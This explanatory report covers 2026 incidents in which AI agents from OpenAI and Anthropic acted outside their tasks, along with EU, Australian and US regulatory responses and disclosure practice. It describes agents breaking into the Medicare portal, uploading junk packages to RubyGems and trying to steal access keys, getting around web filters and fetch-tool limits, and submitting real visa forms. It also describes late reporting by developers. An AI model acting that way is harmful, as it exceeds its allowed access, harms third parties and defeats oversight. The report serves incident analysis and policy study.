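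Transluce's policy also allows it to check developers' fixes. Transluce gives developers representative examples of a flaw but may withhold some attack prompts, so that it can later test whether the developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the examples it received.

### The RubyGems attack

All of these arrangements depend on the person with the report knowing which company to send it to. In May 2026, the volunteers and staff who run RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, did not know which one to contact. Over two days, unknown accounts uploaded more than 2,000 junk packages, some containing code for attacking the site. On 12 May, RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days. It also removed more than 500 packages.

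People at the time thought criminals were behind the RubyGems attack. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described it as aimed at the library's engineers. The security company Socket noticed that many of the packages were collecting documents from British local councils, which was baffling because those documents were already public on the councils' websites.

A different incident provided an explanation four months later. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents had taken over a little-used German wiki and traded answers there while working on a timed test. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) recounts how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search the web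 for the same odd names and phrases. Within hours he was sharing more sites. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which soon counted at least 14 sites. A Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026) described six independent investigations. In one, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI identified 18 previously undisclosed sites.

Wiedermann-Möller was also the first to notice that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx argued this on 11 September in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026), using only the packages as evidence. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, and 15 gave "oai" as their author. Software for detecting machine-written text classed the packages it checked as entirely AI-generated. Agents that returned in June had also requested 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki.

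The names alone are weak evidence, because anyone can type "oai" into a form. The overlap with the wiki is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI had already acknowledged those agents. But only OpenAI has the agents' reasoning, so the researchers couldn't establish why the agents chose RubyGems or whether their attempt to steal users' access keys succeeded.

Kitts and colleagues spoke to RubyGems while preparing the report and found that OpenAI had never told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to say. OpenAI said that the agents' tasks were benign, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face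 hack*. On 15 September it was investigating the report, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*. Benign tasks partly answer the suspicion that OpenAI had ordered an attack, but the agents' behavior is still worrying because they turned to hacking to look up public documents.

Had OpenAI recognised its agents' activity in May, it could have warned RubyGems then about the flaw through which they tried to get the access keys. The flaw was new, and RubyGems patched it more than two months after the attack, when someone discovered it independently. RubyGems also could not address the cause of the attack. It closed registrations and the flood stopped, but agents uploaded five more packages in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

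### Transluce's search of public records

Transluce looked for agents in the records of urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses for its users and publishes many of the results. Agents had been using the service to reach pages they couldn't open directly. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) collected about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The clear evidence begins on 6 March, two months before the first RubyGems package, with weaker signs from November 2025. Some similar activity took place as late as 16 September, a week before publication.

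In three cases, agents that couldn't get data by normal means tried to break into the site that held it: a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the agents seemed to be working on a hacking task. There were few attempts and there is no sign that any succeeded, but the public records are incomplete, so Cable and colleagues can't rule out that some did.

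The researchers linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to OpenAI's wiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. The agents' wider use of urlquery.net also fell sharply on the same day as the activity on the wiki, which is hard to explain unless one operator controlled both. The researchers did not directly link the New Mexico attempt to the agents.

A week later the team published a second set of findings, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). On 17 June agents had made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one crude and unsuccessful attempt to get past its filters. The requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of how well models find obscure facts. Google wrote that test, but more than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Transluce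 told the department about the requests on 25 September, more than three months later, and a department spokesperson said it had seen no effect on its services.

The attention that followed was greater than any single report had produced. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed further activity by its agents on American government sites. Five days later the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said it was investigating the dangers that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies pose to consumers. In *美国前沿模型面临“安全执法”*, a commentary on American enforcement, the Chinese law professor Zheng (2026) adds that the agency reportedly wants evidence from METR too.

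### Reports with no recipient

Transluce couldn't confidently say whose agents had tried to break into the Library and Archives Canada website in May and June. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but other companies' agents could have used them. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, an index of its own and volunteers' findings, labels two entries from October as "Model and operator unknown".

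Such a report can't be delivered, which is rarely true of a report of a software flaw, because a program has a name and a maintainer. A request from an agent looks to a website much like any other request. If the agent works through a scanning service or a web archive, the website's owner sees that service's address. The agent's task is also a poor clue to who is running it, because any company can run a public test, as with the DeepSearchQA requests. Even knowing the model may not be enough to identify who ran it. Another entry in Transluce's index lists GLM 5.2 among the models that tried to get around restrictions on a US government site, but GLM 5.2 has published weights, so the people running it may have no connection with its developer.

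FLARE-AI doesn't solve this, because it can only route a report automatically if the report names a model. A researcher could send the report to every large developer and ask each to search its logs. Only the developer responsible could confirm the match, by comparing the time and content of the requests with its records, and it would then have to admit to an incident that nobody could otherwise prove. The others would spend staff time searching and find nothing. A developer that didn't reply would look the same as one that had searched and found nothing.

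Researchers have published first and waited for a company to respond, which reverses the order of coordinated disclosure. This did little harm in the wiki case, because there was no secret flaw to expose. Publishing first would be riskier in a case like RubyGems if the flaw were still open, so researchers should at least warn the owner of the targeted site beforehand. The owner can then fix the flaw, but the agent's developer may still not know that its model needs repair.

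## The EU AI Act and its first enforcement steps

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to demand information from AI developers, whereas a researcher who suspects OpenAI's agents of attacking a website can only ask the company to check its logs. Through its AI Office, the Commission can also examine a model directly, require the developer to reduce a risk, and have the model withdrawn from the European market. By 6 December it had publicly used only the power to demand information, although Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

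### Developers' duties

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the part of the Act that applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks,
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from a model's development, release or use,
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures, and
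- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Systemic risks include cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers must take corrective measures under their duty to reduce systemic risks, not their duty to report incidents. This obligation is therefore weaker when an incident badly hurts one victim but poses no risk on a European scale.

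The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. A developer can follow the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. One that doesn't must satisfy the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta is the most prominent developer that hasn't, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

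The Code's safety and security chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute summarise. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. These are the main deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the developer becomes aware of it |
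| First report of serious harm to health, property or the environment, or of a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Updates | Every 4 weeks until resolution |
| Final report | Within 60 days after resolution |

The 15-day reporting period starts late if a developer is slow to recognise its own model's involvement. OpenAI's staff found the stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. If the breach counted as serious harm to property, the first report would have been due on 4 August.

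A report has to cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective actions. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in press reports, research papers and databases, and to give users and third parties a clear way to report them. RubyGems could have used such a channel in May if it had known whose agents were uploading the packages.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* does not treat filing a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less afraid to file one. It also warns that relevant records may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer notices an incident, so signatories must already have ways to preserve them.

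After an incident, signatories address it "as appropriate" and take what they have learned into account when they reassess the model's risks. If they judge the risks unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess the risks again, so developers check their own repairs.

### From an alert to an order

Under the Act, a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, most of them academics, can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the Hugging Face breach for METR, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI among the members.

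Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. More than half of the members must vote for it, or at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act on it or close it.

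Companies that build products on a model can use a separate route, the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*, to complain that the model's developer has broken the rules. An independent researcher who only uses or studies the model cannot use this channel, but could take a finding to a panel member, since members can prepare alerts on their own initiative.

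Article 91 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to request any information necessary to assess whether a developer is complying, even if it has received no alert. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers. A third of the panel can also authorise a request for information the panel needs for its own work, although the AI Office may refuse to pass the request on.

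If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, after consulting a board of member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request access for evaluators to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. METR and Redwood had far less access than this at OpenAI.

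When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or other developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the evaluation from conflicts of interest but may make it hard to appoint the people who know the newest models best.

The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the power to demand a repair. The Commission may request a developer to:

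- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation and copyright,
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level, or
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined, so they work much like orders. The first item does not mention Article 55, which sets out developers' duties on systemic risk. If a developer neglects those duties, the Commission can fine it, but must evaluate the model before it can demand a particular safeguard. The article does not require an evaluation before the Commission asks a developer to withdraw a model, only that the step be necessary and appropriate.

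Before any of these requests, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer. During the dialogue over measures, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition cases that companies settle without a formal finding that they broke the law. The developer's engineers probably know better than officials which fix would work, but they may prefer a cheap one, so the result depends on whether the AI Office can judge the offer.

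The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. This emergency power is the EU's nearest equivalent to the US order against Claude Fable 5, but to use it the Commission needs at least preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act.

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company. The same maximum applies whether a developer breaks the Act's substantive rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request to repair it. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least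 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### An invented alert

In the following example, the procedure and the two-week limit come from the law, but the events, numbers and other dates are made up.

1. **Day 1.** A researcher in Spain discovers that agents running on a popular model collect passwords they come across and try them on other websites. Hospitals in three EU countries have recorded such attempts. She sends her evidence to a member of the scientific panel.
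2. **Day 20.** The member has drafted an alert that identifies the developer, describes the attempts and explains why they could spread across the EU. The panel passes it with 34 votes.
3. **Day 30.** The AI Office informs the board of member states and asks the developer for its logs, test results and any earlier internal warnings. It allows three weeks for an answer.
4. **Day 55.** The developer's reply confirms the attempts but does not explain them. After consulting the board, the AI Office appoints experts to evaluate the model. They give it 200 ordinary tasks in which it comes across a password, and it misuses the password in 60 of them.
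5. **Day 100.** In a structured dialogue, the developer offers to put a filter in front of the model immediately and to retrain it within six weeks. It also agrees to let the experts test the result. The Commission makes these commitments binding.
6. **Day 160.** The experts repeat the 200 tasks and add 200 that the developer has never seen. The model misuses a password in one of the old tasks and in three of the new ones.

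In this scenario, the evaluation leads to changes in both the safeguards and the model's training, and someone other than the developer checks those changes. Article 93 doesn't require the outside check on day 160, and the Commission could have accepted the developer's own tests instead. The Commission can reopen closed formal proceedings if the measures prove ineffective or the developer breaks its commitments, but it must first learn that this has happened.

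The procedure is also slow. By comparison, OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and Anthropic had a new classifier 18 days after the US order. An EU investigation is better suited to a persistent fault that a developer disputes or doesn't understand, because a developer that already agrees there is a problem can fix it right away without waiting for the Commission.

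### The first four months of enforcement

Developers' duties began a year before the Commission's power to enforce them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its scientific panel during that year. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

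The Commission had to rely on persuasion during that year. In May, its officials planned a visit to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for European access to its Mythos model, as Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports. The AI Office also held regular technical talks with developers about their compliance. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the Commission's "first tool of choice" even after August, with formal powers for when talks are not enough.

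By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about that month's hacking incidents, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August. In late August it took its first formal step under the Act, asking more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models, according to MLex.

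The Commission did not name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The experts who drafted the Code had expected only 5 to 15 companies to have the systemic-risk duties. Either that number has grown or many of the 30 companies have only the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

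OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). In September, Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the Commission, confirmed that it had also received an incident report about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. "We have seen many losses of control recently," he said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*.

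The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and how well people can monitor models. The Commission's page on the panel mentions the meeting but no alert. Five days later, in Dublin, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

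Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These are sensible subjects to ask about, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not examine OpenAI's safeguards.

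*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations. It cites Bloomberg's report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The table compares the Commission's powers with its public record up to 6 December.

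| Power | What the Commission may do | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Questioned more than 30 companies in August; questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Examine a model, with as much access as the developer's employees have | None announced |
| Commitments (Article 93) | Make a developer's promised repairs binding | None announced |
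| Measures (Article 93) | Require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Interim measures | Keep a model off the market in an emergency | None announced |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, after formal proceedings | None; proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly in preparation |

So no developer is known to have changed a model or a test environment on the Commission's orders. The requests may still have had some effect, since a company that has to describe its containment to a regulator has a reason to improve it first. The replies are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they did.

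Four months is a short time for an EU investigation. Christoph points out that the Commission's early cases against online platforms under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year. The AI Office also has few people for the work. Before its powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone. The Commission would probably need outside experts to evaluate two companies' models while it was still reading replies from more than 30 others.

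### Models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act does not cover their agents' escapes, because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models that developers are still using for research or prototyping. Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption covers testing.

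According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), unnamed Commission officials disagree and think the exemption stops protecting a test once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Bloomberg's sources made a related argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

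The effects argument is reasonable, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was on sale. But the exemption covers testing as an activity, even when a test goes badly wrong. Article 55 gives the Commission better support because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. Much of that wording would be unnecessary if the Act did not cover anything before release.

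The Code also helps the Commission somewhat. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and it calls for continuous risk assessment throughout a model's life, including development before the model reaches the market. They would find it awkward to argue now that this work is outside the AI Office's authority. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it is meant to explain.

Under Recital 97, a developer can sometimes build a general-purpose model into a system for purely internal use without the law treating the model as placed on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that uses such a model in its own business may therefore have to follow the rules even if no customer ever uses it. It is less clear that a hacking test counts as this kind of use.

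Whether the exemption applies may depend on the model. It best protects OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to exempt, because OpenAI had begun releasing it to a small group of partners about two weeks before the intrusion. Whether any of those partners were in the EU may also matter. Faisal lists Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model in Anthropic's three incidents, so the exemption may also apply differently from model to model there.

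Under these texts, the Commission's safest case would be about the models that customers can use. OpenAI's staff had seen agents getting around their restrictions since May. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI considered this behavior when it assessed the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, and would not have to prove that the law covers the test itself. This approach might also narrow the remedy, because the Commission could demand changes to a released model but might have trouble ordering OpenAI to repair the test environment from which the agents escaped.

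When the July breaches happened, the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. Its procedural rules allow a fine up to five years after the conduct, but leave unclear whether it can punish conduct from before August 2026. A failure that continued after that date would be easier to penalise.

### Was the Hugging Face breach a serious incident?

If the Act does apply, OpenAI had to report the breach only if it was a "serious incident". Maarten Herbosch, a member of the scientific panel, and Hannes Bastians argue in Lawfare that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has confirmed receiving a report about the German wiki and has promised to take losses of control seriously, but it has not publicly said whether it considers the Hugging Face breach a serious incident.

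The definition requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face. The breach would be hard to classify as a disruption of critical infrastructure, because the disruption must be irreversible and the company was able to rebuild its machines. The other two kinds are serious harm to property and a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The agents copied private code, which could count as harm to property. Their use of exposed login credentials might also have breached data protection duties, depending on what personal information they reached.

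Whether either harm was serious enough is a matter of judgment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the terms in the definition are vague or undefined, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to design a reporting process. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents for high-risk AI systems, but expressly left out general-purpose models with systemic risk. In November 2025 it published a form for reporting incidents with those models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, but the form does little to help a company decide whether it must report an incident.

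The definition depends on harm that has already occurred, which makes Herbosch and Bastians' concern about future incidents easy to understand. The agent that failed to get malicious code into an open-source project during UK AISI's tests did no known harm, so its attempt would be hard to fit into any of the four categories. But the AI Office would want to hear about failed attacks as well as successful ones, because an agent that escapes and attacks strangers reveals much the same fault in the model either way.

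OpenAI may already be reporting more than the definition requires, since its agents' takeover of a little-used wiki is even less clearly a serious incident than the Hugging Face case. The Commission can also ask about an event that doesn't qualify as serious, as long as it needs the answer to assess compliance. But it has to know about the event first, and a developer that reads the definition narrowly could decide not to report an escape, so the Commission would have to learn of it from the victim or the press.

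## AI agents on Australian and American government websites

Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents itself, but in two other incidents in 2026, the affected governments learned what had happened from the developers. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health statistics website in June, and a model that Anthropic was testing sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. The European Commission can cite a statute when a developer reports late, but Australia is still preparing its first dedicated AI safety law, and the White House has demanded reports without naming a law that requires them.

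### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, whose website is one of those where Transluce later found traces of attempted break-ins. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare.

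The agent had found a way to make the portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. The government said the agent had accessed public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, other personal information or login credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials did not believe at that stage that it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

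The known damage was therefore small. But the flaw was still there in mid-September, so for about twelve weeks anyone else who found it could have used it.

### A month's wait and a public inbox

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the disclosure, drawn from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.

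OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", explained what its model had done with it, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Researchers report software flaws in roughly this way under coordinated disclosure, and a security inbox would have been a reasonable place to report the flaw alone. But OpenAI was also admitting that its own agent had broken into a government system, so the email needed to reach somebody who could decide whether to tell ministers and check other agencies.

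Services Australia was also slow. Its staff first saw the email during a daily inbox check on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking the report on Monday 14 September, started strengthening the portal's security, and confirmed the flaw the next day with the help of penetration testers, who attack systems to test them. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. Some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the incident before they were ready.

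The government could have saved several of those days by monitoring its inbox more closely and having a rule about whom to call. The month OpenAI took is harder to excuse because it had its own agent's records, while Services Australia had to work out whether a stranger's claim was true.

Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time. He described it in a speech at the United Nations, called it "unacceptable", and told Sam Altman he was disappointed that OpenAI had been slow to disclose it, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. By then the government thought that OpenAI's models might have compromised three other government systems.

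### OpenAI's promises to Australia

OpenAI apologised four days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. Fischer and Presta note that it also admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

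The list of affected agencies supports that admission. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported four on 29 September. Within two weeks OpenAI had notified Australia of a sixth government site, according to *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks these incidents. The post also reports that OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day. A review that large takes a long time, so a developer that waits for complete findings will leave the first known victim uninformed while it looks for the others.

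OpenAI promised stronger safeguards and help with Australia's cyber defences. It also said it would work with Australia on practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI. An Australian task force is meant to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in Sydney and outlined new internal measures against rogue agents, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Altman did not attend. Anthropic told the same hearing that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

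Stronger safeguards address the agent's behaviour, and Services Australia could repair its own portal, but the late notice needs a separate fix. OpenAI and the government could agree on a named official to contact and a notification deadline that runs from discovery. Both would be much easier to check than a promise to communicate better. The Australian government has set up its own task force and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. Information Age reports that the breach has also strengthened the government's case for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027.

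### Twenty visa applications

In Anthropic's incident, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test, but the copy failed to load. Hoefer recounts that the model then found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one application for a non-immigrant visa in May and 19 more in August, all incomplete.

Anthropic notified the State Department on Thursday 8 October. A department official said that none of the applications had been processed and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

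Anthropic published its account the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behaviour into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server,
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website,
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool with which the model fetches web pages.

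Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but didn't name the organisations publicly, partly because they had asked it not to. It says the impact was minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. That seems right for the visa forms, but the first kind of behaviour resembles what OpenAI's agent did to the Medicare portal, and readers have only Anthropic's account of how serious its own cases were.

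| | Medicare portal | Visa form |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Task | Research medical spending | Fill in a practice copy of a form |
| Obstacle | The agent couldn't get the health institute's data | The practice copy didn't load |
| What the model did | Broke into a different agency's server | Submitted the real form |
| When it happened | 19 June | May and August |
| When the developer told the agency | 10 September | 8 October |
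| Known effect | The agent read non-public files | The department received 20 incomplete applications |
| Repair | Services Australia hardened the portal; OpenAI strengthened its security measures | Anthropic revised its evaluation process |

Anthropic told the White House that the activity had stopped. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company has since revised how it evaluates models. Such a change can keep a model away from the live form during testing, but stopping the model from looking for a substitute when a tool fails would probably take further training.

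Broken or impossible tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face breach and the incident in UK AISI's tests. Testers can reduce the risk with little effort by checking that a task works before they start. But a customer's website will sometimes fail to load too, so the model has to learn to stop and report the problem.

The "homicide tip" in the EconoTimes headline was a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and disclose it. Most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the report, whereas in the Medicare case OpenAI took nearly two months to find the break-in and another month to report it.

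### A mandatory report with no stated penalty

President Trump set up a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, about two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure. On 9 October the force said in a statement to Axios that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Aydogan reports that the force named no penalty for failing to comply and no way to enforce the demand.

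The force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Stan also reports that the force held its first official meeting on 15 October and did not discuss any new laws or rules there.

This leaves the legal basis in doubt. Officials can't ordinarily bind private companies by issuing a statement. They need a statute, or an agency with existing power under one, and no federal law clearly requires these reports. The accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September doesn't create a legal duty either, since it is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert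 more power over AI companies.

Companies may obey anyway, because the export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June showed that the government can find a legal tool when it wants one. But threatening to use an unrelated power works less well than a rule, because a company can't tell in advance what it has to report or how soon. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police within weeks of detecting the false tip, but more than two months after its model sent it, so whether it met a duty to report "immediately" depends on which date counts.

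Emil Michael, a defence under secretary and a vice chair of the force, is designing a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In mid-November he was still working with companies on a standard way to report incidents. The force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days after its first meeting, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects, one of which is "model control and accountability".

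### Ten voluntary practices

The day after the force met, NIST, the NSA and CISA published advice that is more precise than the force's demand but purely voluntary. The agencies arrange ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors |
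| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

The agencies call an event a control incident when the AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident when a computer system or information is the target. The Medicare break-in was both, while the visa applications look like only a control incident, because the model used a public form without breaking into anything. A jailbreak by itself is usually neither, since a person told the model what to do. Michael's planned system would cover jailbreaks too, so the government will need to decide how the two sets of reports relate to each other.

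The agencies also ask for reports of near misses. A visa application that the model completed but failed to send would probably qualify. It would have harmed nobody, and Anthropic would have learned from it in May that its practice form needed fixing.

The agencies recommend restricting agents to a strict list of permitted network addresses where possible, which would have helped more in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. Such a list would have kept Anthropic's model away from the live State Department site with little effect on its task, which needed only the practice copy. It would have suited OpenAI's agent less well, because an agent that researches medical spending has to visit sites that nobody listed beforehand. For that kind of work, a developer depends more on clear limits in the agent's instructions and on monitoring that can stop the agent, both of which the agencies also recommend.

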